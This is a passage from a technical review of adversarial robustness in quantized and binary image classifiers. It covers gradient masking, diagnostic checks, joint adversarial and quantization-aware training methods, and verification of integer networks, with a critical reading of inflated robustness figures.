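| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
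| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

A single multiplication of the logits removes all the apparent robustness. The binary-weight rows are the clearest evidence for saturation, because those networks do not round activations, so the attacker's gradients are exact within the limits of floating-point arithmetic. These networks also easily produce large logit gaps, because the last layer of a ResNet-18 sums 512 features, here with weights of +1 or −1.

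A measurement on 500 correctly classified images supports this. If all of an image's 3,072 pixel values have a nonzero gradient, the vector of gradient signs has length √3072 ≈ 55.4. In the ResNet-18 with binary weights, the average length was 43.9, and rescaling restored it to the full value. If the zeros came from images whose gradient was zero everywhere, about a fifth of the images gave the attacker no gradient.

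AutoAttack already contains a partial remedy. Its APGD-DLR component maximises a ratio of differences between logits, and multiplying every logit by the same number leaves such a ratio unchanged. Against the VGG-16 with binary weights and activations, APGD with this loss cut accuracy from 78.01% to 0.38%. It still left 8.23% for the VGG-16 with binary weights and 6.32% for the fully binary ResNet-18. Robustness claims that rest on plain PGD are therefore the most doubtful. (On adversarially trained binary networks, rescaling removes two points at most.)

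The problem did not appear on ImageNet, where Gupta and Ajanthan report that ordinary FGSM and PGD succeeded completely against binary networks. Binary networks for that dataset usually keep the first and last layers in floating point and add learned scaling factors. This fits the mechanism, since the last layer largely determines the size of the logits.

In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) found no gradient masking on CIFAR-10 when they quantized only the weights, even to one bit. Accuracy under an iterated FGSM attack was 7%, the same as at full precision. They had left the first and last layers unquantized, and the logits varied about as much as in the full-precision network.

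### Jumps in the activations

Rounded activations cause a different problem, which rescaling the logits does not fix. Bernhard and colleagues also quantized weights and activations together. The two FGSM attacks and SPSA each have a perturbation budget of about 8, while the Carlini–Wagner attack and ZOO have no fixed budget.

| Bits | Clean | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | SPSA | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
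| Full precision | 89% | 12% | 7% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 88% | 18% | 6% | 5% | 0% | 73% |
| 2 | 87% | 19% | 6% | 6% | 0% | 83% |
| 1 | 79% | 66% | 66% | 11% | 16% | 56% |

At 2 and 4 bits, attacks that use the straight-through estimator work about as well as at full precision. At 1 bit, both FGSM attacks only reduce accuracy to 66%, while SPSA reduces it to 16% within the same budget.

Gradient masking can also affect attacks that need no gradients from the network, if they estimate gradients from its outputs, as SPSA and ZOO do. ZOO shifts one pixel up and down by a small amount h and divides the difference between the two outputs by 2h. If the activations are rounded, such a small shift usually crosses no rounding threshold, and the estimate is zero. When it does cross one, the estimate is very large. For example, a jump of 0.4 with h = 0.0001 gives a slope of 2,000. SPSA shifts all pixels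 at once in random directions and averages many trials, which smooths over the jumps and probably explains why it succeeds where ZOO fails.

### The Tanh control

The networks in the examples so far had no defence, but masking can also inflate the results of adversarial training. Rakin and colleagues proposed 2-bit Tanh activations as a defence, combined with PGD adversarial training, and reported a large gain. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in an appendix, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They added a version with ReLU6, which clips activations to between 0 and 6, and a transfer attack from an adversarially trained VGG-16.

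| Activations | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2-bit, Tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2-bit, ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

The Tanh network's 71% robust accuracy would be close to the record for any network on CIFAR-10, and no ResNet-18 comes near it. The figure is misleading, because the transfer attack lowers accuracy by over nine points more than the white-box attack does. On the other two networks, the transfer attack is the weaker one, as expected.

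Both quantized networks use 2 bits, so Lin and colleagues blame the Tanh. Its derivative is 1 − tanh²(z), which is about 0.01 at z = 3, and multiplying a few such derivatives makes the Jacobian tiny. The Jacobian is the second factor of the gradient, whereas the problem in the binary networks was the first factor.

Their appendix also shows that gradient masking can come from the training method rather than the quantizer. A Wide ResNet trained on FGSM examples kept 94.18% accuracy under white-box FGSM, but only 51.65% under FGSM examples generated from another network.

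### Integer networks on microcontrollers

Researchers usually attack a floating-point simulation of a quantized network, which rounds values as it runs. Microcontrollers run networks in integer arithmetic, with number formats that vary by layer, and provide no gradients. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, studied such networks after 8-bit post-training quantization. They used direct attacks that need only the network's outputs, as well as adversarial examples transferred from the floating-point originals.

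On CIFAR-10, Costa and Pinto's 8-bit network had 87.5% clean accuracy and kept 82.3% under a direct Square attack, while the same attack reduced the floating-point original to 6.1%. But Square examples crafted on the original reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 29.9%, and transferred AutoAttack examples reduced it to 9.8%. Square estimates no gradient, so uninformative gradients cannot explain why the direct attack failed. One possible explanation, which Costa and Pinto did not test, is that the output probabilities are rounded as well. If they come in steps of 1/256, confidences of 99.9% and 99.7% become identical, and the attack cannot detect that a change has helped.

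Costa and Pinto conclude that lower precision moves images further from the decision boundary. They base this on the Boundary attack, which looks for a small perturbation using only predicted labels. The perturbations it found had an average Euclidean length of 1.38 on the 8-bit network and 0.19 on the original. The transfer results contradict their conclusion, because AutoAttack perturbations with an average length of 0.17 fooled the 8-bit network on about nine images in ten. For most images the boundary must therefore be close, and the Boundary attack did not find the nearest part of it.

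Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues argued in *Breaking TinyML* (2026) that 8-bit microcontroller networks seem robust because researchers test them with attacks designed for floating-point models. They trained a floating-point copy of the target on the target's predicted labels and attacked the copy at ε = 8. The resulting examples reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0% for the 8-bit network and from 84.8% to 40.2% for its floating-point counterpart. On a person-detection task, the most effective attack only reduced accuracy from 86.1% to 73.4%.

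The nearly equal CIFAR-10 results support Huckelberry and colleagues' main point, that rounding to 8 bits gives little protection, but not their further claim that the attack exploits a weakness specific to quantized hardware. They infer this weakness because other attacks beat theirs on floating-point networks but lose to it on 8-bit ones. However, they took the figures for those other attacks from Costa and Pinto, who used different budgets, such as 0.01 for the ℓ∞ version of Square, compared with 0.03 in Huckelberry and colleagues' experiments, so the size of their attack's advantage is uncertain.

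*Securing LLMs in the Wild* goes further and states that transfer attacks are often more successful against quantized networks than against full-precision ones. The two microcontroller studies offer little support for this claim. In one, the difference was about two points. In the other, the adversarial examples were usually less effective when transferred to the 8-bit network.

### Checks for a quantized network

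Athalye and colleagues listed several symptoms of masked gradients. For quantized networks, four comparisons do most of the work, each at a fixed budget.

| Comparison | Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White-box and transfer attacks | The transfer attack succeeds more often | 2-bit Tanh network: 71% white-box, 62% transfer |
| One step and many steps | More steps do not help | 1-bit network: 66% under both FGSM attacks |
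| Gradient-based and gradient-free attacks | The gradient-free attack succeeds more often | 1-bit network: 66% under iterated FGSM, 16% under SPSA |
| The same attack on an undefended full-precision network, ε = 8 | Accuracy stays well above zero | Wide ResNet under FGSM: 39% |

The last comparison tests the attack rather than the network. An attack that leaves an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 39% accuracy is too weak to show that any other network is robust. The same is true of an attack that leaves an undefended quantized network with that accuracy, since nothing in the network's training would make it robust.

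A larger budget should also help the attacker. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 128 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can score above 10% against a competent attack.

In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) ran most of these checks on networks that decode brain signals and found no gradient masking at 8 bits. One of the networks, EEGNet, had 22.6% accuracy under direct PGD after post-training quantization and 22.8% at full precision. Adversarial examples transferred from the full-precision network left the quantized one with 22.8% accuracy, so the direct attack was very slightly stronger, as expected when gradients are not masked. In a pilot, attacks of 10, 20 and 50 steps gave the same accuracy. The gradients of the two networks were nearly parallel (cosine similarity 0.998).

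They also ran the quantized networks on a small Nvidia computer, where the predictions matched the simulation in 95 to 98% of cases. The device fell back on floating point for some layers, so this is a milder test than running the networks on a microcontroller. Still, the result suggests that a simulated 8-bit network is a reasonable stand-in for the deployed one.

### Limits of the checks

Gradient masking can be severe without producing every warning sign. Gupta and Ajanthan ran three checks on their binary ResNet-18 networks. Two indicated masking, since more attack steps did not help and transfer attacks were more successful than white-box ones. But a larger perturbation budget did increase the attack's success, as it would in a network with informative gradients. They attribute this increase to PGD's random first step, which changes the image even if the gradient is zero.

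Other outcomes are ambiguous. Extra steps also stop helping when an attack has already found all the adversarial examples that exist, as in the pilot by Rehman and Shafique, so a plateau suggests masking only if another attack lowers accuracy further. A weak transfer attack also proves little, because examples may lose their effect for reasons unrelated to masking. Bernhard and colleagues found that FGSM examples transferred poorly between bit widths, even between networks that showed no masking.

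A defence can pass all five of the checks that Athalye and colleagues proposed and still have uninformative gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* for a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or activations. On 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 50.9% accuracy under PGD, and adding noise to the weights raised this to 60.6%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without the defence. This failure does not carry over to most quantizers, because they involve no randomness, but it does apply to schemes that round at random when the network runs, such as the one that Galloway and colleagues recommended.

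## Training for low precision and adversarial inputs together

Adversarial training perturbs the input images at each step, and quantization-aware training rounds the weights and activations, so the two can share a training loop. The attack must then use gradients that pass through rounded layers. If those gradients are useless, the perturbed images are barely harder to classify than clean ones, and the trained network can appear robust only because the same attack fails again at test time.

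### One training step

A network in quantization-aware training has two sets of weights. The stored weights θ are in full precision and change slightly at every step. Rounding them gives the weights θ_q that the network actually computes with:

θ_q = Q(θ)

For a batch of images x with labels y, PGD then searches for a perturbation δ. It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats this update, usually seven times (PGD-7):

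δ ← clip( δ + a · sign(∇_δ ℓ(f_q(x + δ; θ_q), y)), from −ε to ε )

Here f_q is the network with rounded activations, and a is the attack's step size. Each update takes a forward pass through the rounded network and a backward pass in which the straight-through estimator carries the gradient past the rounding. The weights stay fixed during the search. The perturbed images then give the training loss:

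L = ℓ(f_q(x + δ; θ_q), y)

Finally, the optimiser computes the gradient of this loss at the rounded weights but applies it to the stored ones, with learning rate η:

θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ_q

Storing an unrounded copy of each weight lets small updates add up until they change the rounded weight that the network uses. Suppose the quantization step is 0.2 and the stored weight is 0.29, which the network rounds to 0.2. An update of 0.015 raises the stored weight to 0.305, which is above the rounding threshold of 0.3, so the network now uses 0.4. Adding 0.015 to the rounded weight instead would give 0.215, which rounds back to 0.2.

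The same backward pass also adjusts the quantizer. In PACT, for example, the derivative of the output with respect to the clipping threshold is 1 for activations above the threshold and 0 for the rest, so joint training adapts the threshold to activations from perturbed images.

PGD-7 needs seven forward and backward passes to find the perturbation and an eighth to update the weights, while ordinary training needs one. Li and colleagues call this a sevenfold increase, which counts only the additional passes. The measured slowdown can be larger. When Tao and Wong (2022) trained a 4-bit ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 in *ODG-Q*, each epoch took 8.1 seconds with ordinary training, 73.1 seconds with five PGD steps and 89.0 seconds with seven, about eleven times as long as ordinary training.

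### Which network to attack, and how to normalise it

Fu and colleagues run PGD-7 through the quantized network, as in the step above, because they found that adversarial examples lose some of their effect when transferred between precisions. Attacking the full-precision copy instead would give exact gradients, and one set of perturbed images could serve several bit widths, but the quantized network would train on weaker attacks than it will face.

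Batch normalization uses the mean and variance of each channel in the current batch during training, but at test time it uses averages collected earlier, which depend on the bit width and on whether the images were perturbed. The network of Fu and colleagues switches between precisions, so it has separate statistics for each one. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) describes recomputing the statistics on the whole training set once training ends, as a precaution. In a binary network, even a small error in these statistics can change an activation. For example, if a value lies 0.05 above the channel mean and the stored mean is 0.1 too high, its sign flips and the activation changes from +1 to −1.

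In the same paper, the training attacks get stronger gradually. The budget ε grows from zero to its final value over the first 100 passes through the data, and the number of PGD steps grows from 0 to 10 over the first 50. The backward pass replaces the sign function's derivative with an approximation that has one adjustable parameter, chosen to make PGD succeed as often as possible on a sample of training images, which is a sensible safeguard against gradient masking.

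### Binary and multi-bit networks

Binary networks are harder to train adversarially. *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that adversarial training helped a full-precision CIFAR-10 network substantially but a binary one very little, and that the binary network needed careful tuning to converge at all. The paper suggests this is because weights with only two values cannot adjust to all the variations in the perturbed images. A larger network may partly compensate.

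*An Integrated Approach to Produce Robust Models with High Efficiency* (2020) compares adversarially trained ResNet-20 networks with floating-point and binary weights. Using binary weights reduced clean accuracy from 76.3% to 66.8%, and accuracy under the strongest of three attacks from 46.7% to 40.7%. A binary network with about twice as many parameters reached 70.3% and 43.3%, so the extra capacity recovered less than half of each loss.

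Adversarial training still seems to be the best defence for binary networks. *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark of these networks, compares five defences under PGD. Ordinary PGD adversarial training gave the highest accuracy, 68.0%, against 2.8% for the undefended network. TRADES, a variant that also penalises differences between the predictions on clean and perturbed images, reached 65.4%. JPEG compression of the input reached 48.7%, which is suspiciously high for a defence without robust training. The ranking of the two training methods is probably more reliable than the absolute figures.

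Multi-bit networks are a compromise between binary and ordinary low-precision ones. They approximate each weight array W by a weighted sum of binary arrays, called bases:

W ≈ α₁B₁ + α₂B₂ + α₃B₃

Multi-bit convolutional networks approximate both weights and activations as combinations of binary bases. With three bases for each, one convolution becomes nine binary convolutions that can run in parallel. Frickenstein, Sampath and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-bit Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained such a network adversarially on CIFAR-10. Compared with a full-precision ResNet-56, its accuracy was 13.6 points higher under 20-step PGD and 2.4 points lower on clean inputs, and it used a seventh of the bit operations.

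Frickenstein and colleagues' own analysis gives a reason to doubt the robustness gain. They expect multi-bit networks to resist gradient attacks because the straight-through estimator approximates the sign function crudely, and expect this resistance to weaken as more bases improve the approximation. The mechanism they describe is gradient masking, but they rule it out because their attack uses the straight-through estimator, so its gradients do not vanish. However, nonzero gradients can still point in a poor direction, as they did in the 1-bit network of Bernhard and colleagues.

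### Where the weights start

Li and colleagues compared starting points and training strategies for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They took their robust starting weights from an adversarially trained full-precision network with 77.06% clean and 46.43% robust accuracy. They fine-tuned existing weights for 60 epochs and trained from random weights for 200. The results below are for 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4), with PGD at ε = 8.

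| Starting weights | Training at W4A4 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | None (post-training quantization) | 76.16% | 47.84% |
| Robust | Clean images | 88.95% | 0.10% |
| Robust | Adversarial | 76.18% | 48.48% |
| Random | Adversarial | 72.17% | 45.83% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 64.95% | 50.29% |
| Robust | Distillation | 74.40% | 45.10% |
| Random | Distillation | 74.21% | 34.58% |
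| Ordinary | Distillation | 69.98% | 19.40% |

The clearest result is that quantization-aware fine-tuning on clean images, the usual way to recover accuracy after rounding, cuts robust accuracy to 0.10%. It also raises clean accuracy by nearly 13 points. An engineer who downloads a robust model and fine-tunes it this way for a 4-bit chip therefore ends up with a network that has virtually no robustness, and can't detect the problem by measuring clean accuracy.

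Adversarial fine-tuning preserves the robustness but adds little to it. It beats rounding the robust network by 0.64 points under attack and 0.02 points on clean images, but requires 60 passes with PGD in each. At 4 bits, with a good post-training quantizer, it may not be worth the extra computation. It is more useful where rounding alone fails, as rounding did in the 3-bit networks of Song and colleagues.

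Training from random weights is almost as accurate under attack as starting from a robust full-precision network, but its clean accuracy is four points lower. It also takes more than three times as many passes through the data, not counting the training of the full-precision network.

Starting from ordinary weights gives the lowest clean accuracy in the table and the highest robust accuracy, 50.29%. The robust accuracy is hard to explain, since the same recipe reached only 37 to 41% at 6 bits, 8 bits and full precision. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the result could be due to chance or gradient masking. They list AutoAttack among their tests but measured these networks with PGD, which cannot determine which explanation is correct.

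Distillation avoids the computation needed to craft attacks. The quantized network (the student) learns to imitate a robust full-precision network (the teacher), using a method that Vaishnavi and colleagues developed for transferring robustness between architectures. Each training step needs an extra forward pass through the teacher but no PGD. The method also works with little data. A student initialized with robust weights and trained on only 1% of the training images had 43.42% robust accuracy.

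However, that student started from the teacher's weights. Rounding those weights without any training gave 47.84% robust accuracy, so distillation lost 2.7 points instead of transferring any robustness. A student that started from random weights reached only 34.58%. In this experiment, distillation is good at preventing the forgetting that occurs on clean images, where the same starting weights ended at 0.10%.

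*An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that, on several datasets, networks already pruned or quantized became about as robust as adversarially trained ones after adversarial fine-tuning alone. Engineers can therefore add robustness after compression, as long as the last stage of training includes adversarial examples.

### ODG-Q: recycling perturbations

Tao and Wong tried to get the benefit of adversarial training using only as much computation as ordinary training. Their method, ODG-Q, uses one backward pass for the attack instead of seven and carries perturbations over from one batch to the next.

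The method keeps a stored perturbation p with the shape of a whole batch, initially zero. For each new batch x, it adds p to the images, takes one gradient step on the result, and adds that step both to the images and to the store:

x_g = x + clip(p, from −ε to ε)

u = ε_l · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f_q(x_g), y))

x_adv = x_g + u

p ← p + u

The local step size ε_l controls how much each batch contributes. Because p is indexed by batch position, not by image, each image receives a perturbation built up on other images, plus one step of its own. ODG-Q can keep up to six such stores and update them at different rates, which should make the perturbations more varied. Going from one store to six changed accuracy under PGD by 0.1 percentage points.

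The training loss has a second term that pulls the features of clean and perturbed images together:

L = ℓ(f_q(x_adv), y) + λ · d_MMD

The maximum mean discrepancy, d_MMD, is a distance between two groups of data points. It passes every point through a nonlinear mapping φ and measures how far apart the two group averages are:

d_MMD(S, T) = ‖ average of φ over S − average of φ over T ‖

Tao and Wong apply it to the output of the last convolution, with λ = 3. Each batch needs two backward passes, so they cut the number of epochs from 300 to 150. Training on CIFAR-10 took 41 minutes in total, compared with 40.5 for ordinary training and 445 for PGD-7.

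They also bound the error under attack by the average error on the perturbed training images plus a constant times d_MMD between the perturbed and clean images. The proof relies on the claim that the distance from the perturbed training images to the attacker's images is at most some constant times their distance to the clean images. Such a constant exists for any two positive distances, but the proof doesn't limit its size, and it may have to grow as training shrinks d_MMD. The bound therefore provides no usable guarantee.

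### Testing the 81.1%

The following CIFAR-10 results are for a 4-bit ResNet-20 at ε = 8, with ODG-Q using four stores. Free adversarial training is an older shortcut that uses one backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation.

| Training | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5% | 9.1% | 22.8% | 40.5 min |
| PGD-5 | 72.1% | 54.5% | 44.0% | 365 min |
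| PGD-7 | 65.5% | 62.0% | 43.7% | 445 min |
| Free adversarial training | 83.9% | 22.9% | 28.8% | 64 min |
| Defensive Quantization | 84.7% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 46 min |
| ODG-Q | 84.9% | 81.1% | 46.7% | 41 min |
| ODG-Q without feature alignment | 88.7% | 18.8% | 39.8% | not given |

If the 81.1% were real, a network with about 0.27 million parameters would beat the RobustBench record of 73.71%, set by a far larger full-precision network. Li and colleagues got 46 to 50% from the same architecture at the same precision.

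Tao and Wong's own transfer attack refutes the figure by lowering accuracy to 46.7%, and a stronger attack would probably lower it further.

White-box gradient attacks are barely more effective than random noise on this network, which keeps 82.2% accuracy under Gaussian noise, 81.5% under FGSM and 81.1% under twenty steps of PGD. A version of ODG-Q without stored perturbations has 77.1% accuracy on clean images and the same accuracy under FGSM and PGD, but transferred examples reduce its accuracy to 46.8%.

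The attack is also weak in general. An ordinary full-precision ResNet-20 keeps 21.2% accuracy under it, while a strong PGD attack at ε = 8 leaves almost none. The step size of 4, half the budget, may contribute by making the search coarse. Even on the networks trained with PGD, transferred examples lower accuracy more than white-box ones, so the 62.0% for PGD-7 is inflated too.

Feature alignment appears to cause most of the false robustness. Adding it raises white-box accuracy by 62 points but accuracy under transfer attacks by only 7. Training on one-step attacks can encourage gradient masking, as in the FGSM-trained network of Lin and colleagues, and a loss that rewards identical features for clean and perturbed images would encourage it further. Rounding is not the main cause, because full-precision ODG-Q reached 82.5% under PGD, slightly more than under FGSM, a weaker attack.

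The transfer results don't rule out that ODG-Q provides some real protection. Its accuracy under transfer attacks is 46.7%, slightly above the 43.7% of PGD-7, and it has much higher clean accuracy and takes less than a tenth of the training time. But both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the experiments don't show how far each is above the true value.

Results on ImageNet are more modest and more believable. Tao and Wong used a ResNet-18 and perturbation budgets of 1 and 2, well below the usual 4.

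| ImageNet ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD, ε = 1 / 2 | Transferred PGD, ε = 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, ordinary | 69.9% | 40.5% / 17.5% | 61.8% / 55.3% |
| 4-bit, ODG-Q | 69.9% | 43.8% / 21.3% | 63.2% / 58.1% |
| 1-bit, ordinary | 48.9% | 41.3% / 37.2% | 34.6% / 26.7% |
| 1-bit, ODG-Q | 47.3% | 44.2% / 41.9% | 36.1% / 27.7% |

At 4 bits, ODG-Q gains three to four points without losing clean accuracy, and the white-box attack is the stronger one, as expected. Changing the number of stores gives nearly the same result, about 43.6% and 21.3%. The attack settings were the same as on CIFAR-10, so PGD took steps of 4 within a budget of 1 or 2. Each step therefore moves every pixel to one end of its permitted range, and intermediate values are never tested. An attack with smaller steps would probably lower all the white-box figures and might erase the gain.

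The 1-bit networks show the same sign of gradient masking as the CIFAR-10 networks. At ε = 2, the network trained with ODG-Q has 41.9% accuracy under white-box PGD but only 27.7% under transferred examples. The ordinary binary network has a similar gap, so binarization itself probably masks the gradient here. Under the transfer attack, ODG-Q improves the 1-bit network's accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 points.

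### Training against adversarial patches

Two recent methods deal with a different attacker, who may change a few pixels as much as desired instead of changing every pixel slightly. The result is an adversarial patch, such as a 6 × 6 square on a 32 × 32 CIFAR image, which covers 3.5% of it. If M is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch P and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

x_adv = x · (1 − M) + P · M

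Papers in this literature report the attack success rate, where lower is better for the defender, so their numbers are not comparable with robust accuracy at ε = 8.

In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) crafted adversarial patches on full-precision networks and applied them to quantized ones. LAVAN patches fooled a full-precision ResNet-56 on 86.4% of attempts, a 4-bit version on 76.2% and a 2-bit version on 73.1%. GAP patches lost much more of their effect, falling from 84.4% at full precision to 54.2% at 4 bits and 47.9% at 2 bits. Quantization therefore weakens some patches considerably, but not enough to serve as a defence.

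The QADT-R method changes the joint training step in three ways. It crafts the patches through the quantized network, picks a bit width at random from 32, 8, 5, 4 and 2 for every step, and adds random noise to the gradients in half of the steps. The noise is meant to keep attackers from optimising their patches, but it is added only during training, so an attacker who has the finished network can compute its gradients without noise.

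Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2026), in *TriQDef*, which appeared at the ICLR conference, took another approach. A single set of weights serves all five bit widths, and training penalises the network if different bit widths react to a patch in similar ways:

L = L_clean + L_adv + 0.8 · L_features + 0.5 · L_gradients

The first two terms of the loss are the classification losses on clean and patched images. The third measures how similar the internal features are across bit widths by comparing their edges and edge directions. The fourth does the same for the gradients with respect to the image. Training adds lower bit widths gradually, because starting with all of them makes it unstable. By default, the patches come from a collection crafted in advance on the full-precision network, which saves time. Training takes about 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as ordinary quantization-aware training, far less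 than it would take with PGD-7.

These are the LAVAN results for 4-bit networks on CIFAR-10. Unfamiliar patches differ from the training patches in size, position or the bit width at which the attacker crafted them.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of familiar patches | Success of unfamiliar patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization-aware only | 80.5% | 76.2% | not given |
| With patches at one bit width | 77.8% | 43.2% | 67.8% |
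| *Double-Win Quant* | not given | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| QADT-R | 77.2% | 20.5% | 22.3% |
| TriQDef | 78.2% | 28.4% | 29.1% |

Both methods resist unfamiliar patches much better than simple training on patches does. *Double-Win Quant*, which randomises the precision to resist pixel-level attacks, does not protect against patches. This is plausible because a patch crafted at one precision keeps most of its effect at another.

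Several inconsistencies make the exact numbers doubtful. In the main comparison, the attack success rate against QADT-R falls from 28.5% at full precision to 19.3% at 2 bits. In the experiment that removes one component at a time, however, the rate against the complete method rises from 24.8% to 31.3% as precision falls. That experiment still supports crafting attacks through the quantized network, since the success rate at 4 bits rises from 29.5% to 38.2% without this component, but only to 31.7% without the gradient noise. For TriQDef, one table lists the robust accuracy of simple patch training on ImageNet as 53.4% at full precision and 37.1% at 2 bits. Another table lists the same numbers as attack success rates, so at least one of the two is probably wrong.

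The two papers also give no separate results for patches optimised by gradient ascent against the finished, defended network. TriQDef did limit the success rate of a black-box attack to 22.8% at 4 bits, where the attack adapts its patch by querying the target. But TriQDef in particular makes patches hard to transfer between bit widths, which is of little use if the attacker knows the bit width and optimises the patch at that precision from the start.

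The pixel-level tests in the 2025 paper show how unreliable plain PGD can be on quantized networks. At ε = 0.03 (about 8/255), a quantization-aware network with no defence kept 52.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD. With PGD-7 adversarial training, a full-precision network kept 74.5% and a quantized one 68.6%. If these are CIFAR-10 networks, as the patch sizes suggest, the full-precision figure exceeds the RobustBench record, even though the network's clean accuracy is only 78.3%. Guesmi and colleagues say joint training lets the network adapt to quantized gradients, but results from such a weak attack cannot support that explanation.

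### Consistency without an attack

A network can also learn to ignore small changes without seeing any adversarial examples. Soltan Mohammadi, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *RESQ*, build on a method called bit plane feature consistency, which compares each training image with a coarser copy of itself. To make the copy x_c, they add a little random noise and then set the lowest k bits of every pixel to zero. With k = 4, the noise is at most 4 units, and a pixel of 157 becomes 144 or 160, depending on the noise. The loss penalises any difference between the logits g of the two versions:

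L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · ‖g(x) − g(x_c)‖²

This needs a second forward pass but no search for a perturbation. It has the same weakness as the feedback learning of Song and colleagues, in that removing bits produces an essentially random change rather than one chosen by an attacker.

RESQ quantizes the network last, after a further stage that trains it to tolerate flipped bits in its weights, so the network never trains with rounding and perturbed images together. A search tries different bit widths until the weights meet set targets for accuracy and fault tolerance, but the paper does not state the chosen widths. The stages also affect each other. The consistency loss made a ResNet-18 more sensitive to flipped bits, whereas fault training afterwards improved its accuracy under FGSM as well.

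Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues plot accuracy under FGSM as the budget grows, and compare the final networks under several attacks at one budget each. These are the results for PGD, with budgets on a 0 to 1 scale:

| Network and dataset | Budget | Quantized baseline | RESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 12.7% | 31.0% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 12.3% | 27.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0, traffic signs | 0.001 | 46.6% | 83.6% |
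| Swin-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 0.0005 | 28.0% | 27.5% |

A budget of 0.1 is about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, three times the usual 8. An undefended CIFAR-10 network should have no accuracy left at that budget, so a baseline of 12.7% suggests that the attack was weak or that the budget applies after the pixels are rescaled. In either case, the 31.0% cannot be compared with robust accuracy at ε = 8.

The budgets for the other two networks, 0.001 and 0.0005, are about a quarter and an eighth of one grey level. Saving the attacked image in an ordinary 8-bit file would round every pixel back to its original value. The 37-point gain on traffic signs therefore applies only to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers directly into the network.

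## Proving robustness for the integer network that is deployed

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A verifier tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the predicted class. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy because the verifier can fail to prove that a robust image is robust.

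Gradient masking cannot inflate certified accuracy, because the proof must cover every permitted perturbation, including those that no attack would find. But a proof holds only for the network that the verifier analysed, and most verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic.

### Why a proof does not carry over

Suppose that an image is a single pixel x, and that a network computes two activations from it, h = 0.35x and g = 0.65x. The logit of class A is 2h, and the logit of class B is g. Without rounding, A leads by 0.7x − 0.65x = 0.05x, so the network chooses A for every positive x. For the image x = 5 and a budget of 1, this proves robustness. Rounding both activations to the nearest integer changes the result:

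| x | A, exact | B, exact | A, rounded | B, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4 | 4 |

The rounded network still classifies the original image correctly, and by a wider margin than before. But lowering the pixel to 4, which is inside the region that the proof covered, now changes the class to B.

Adding bits makes rounding errors smaller, but it does not make every image more robust. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, give the example of 5/16, which rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. If the correct class requires a value above 0.3, the network is right with one or three bits and wrong with two.

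They also measured the effect on a small MNIST network with two hidden layers, which they quantized after training. To verify it, they encoded its exact integer arithmetic as a logical formula that has a solution only if some image within the budget receives a different class. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether such a solution exists, then either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none. The table covers the 244 images for which every verification finished in time, with budgets of 1 or 2.

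| Bits | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images robust only at full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% |
| Full precision | 94.7% | 91.4% | – |

The last column shows how often a proof for the full-precision network would not have held for the quantized one. Most of the 25% at 6 bits is probably not due to attacks, since that network misclassifies 26.6% of the unaltered images. The 0.4% at 9 and 10 bits corresponds to a single image.

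Overall robust accuracy never fell as bits were added, but some individual images lost robustness: they were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10. An iterated FGSM attack failed to find adversarial examples for about four of the 33 non-robust images at 7 bits and missed none at 10, so relying on the attack slightly overestimated robustness at low precision.

### The cost of an exact answer

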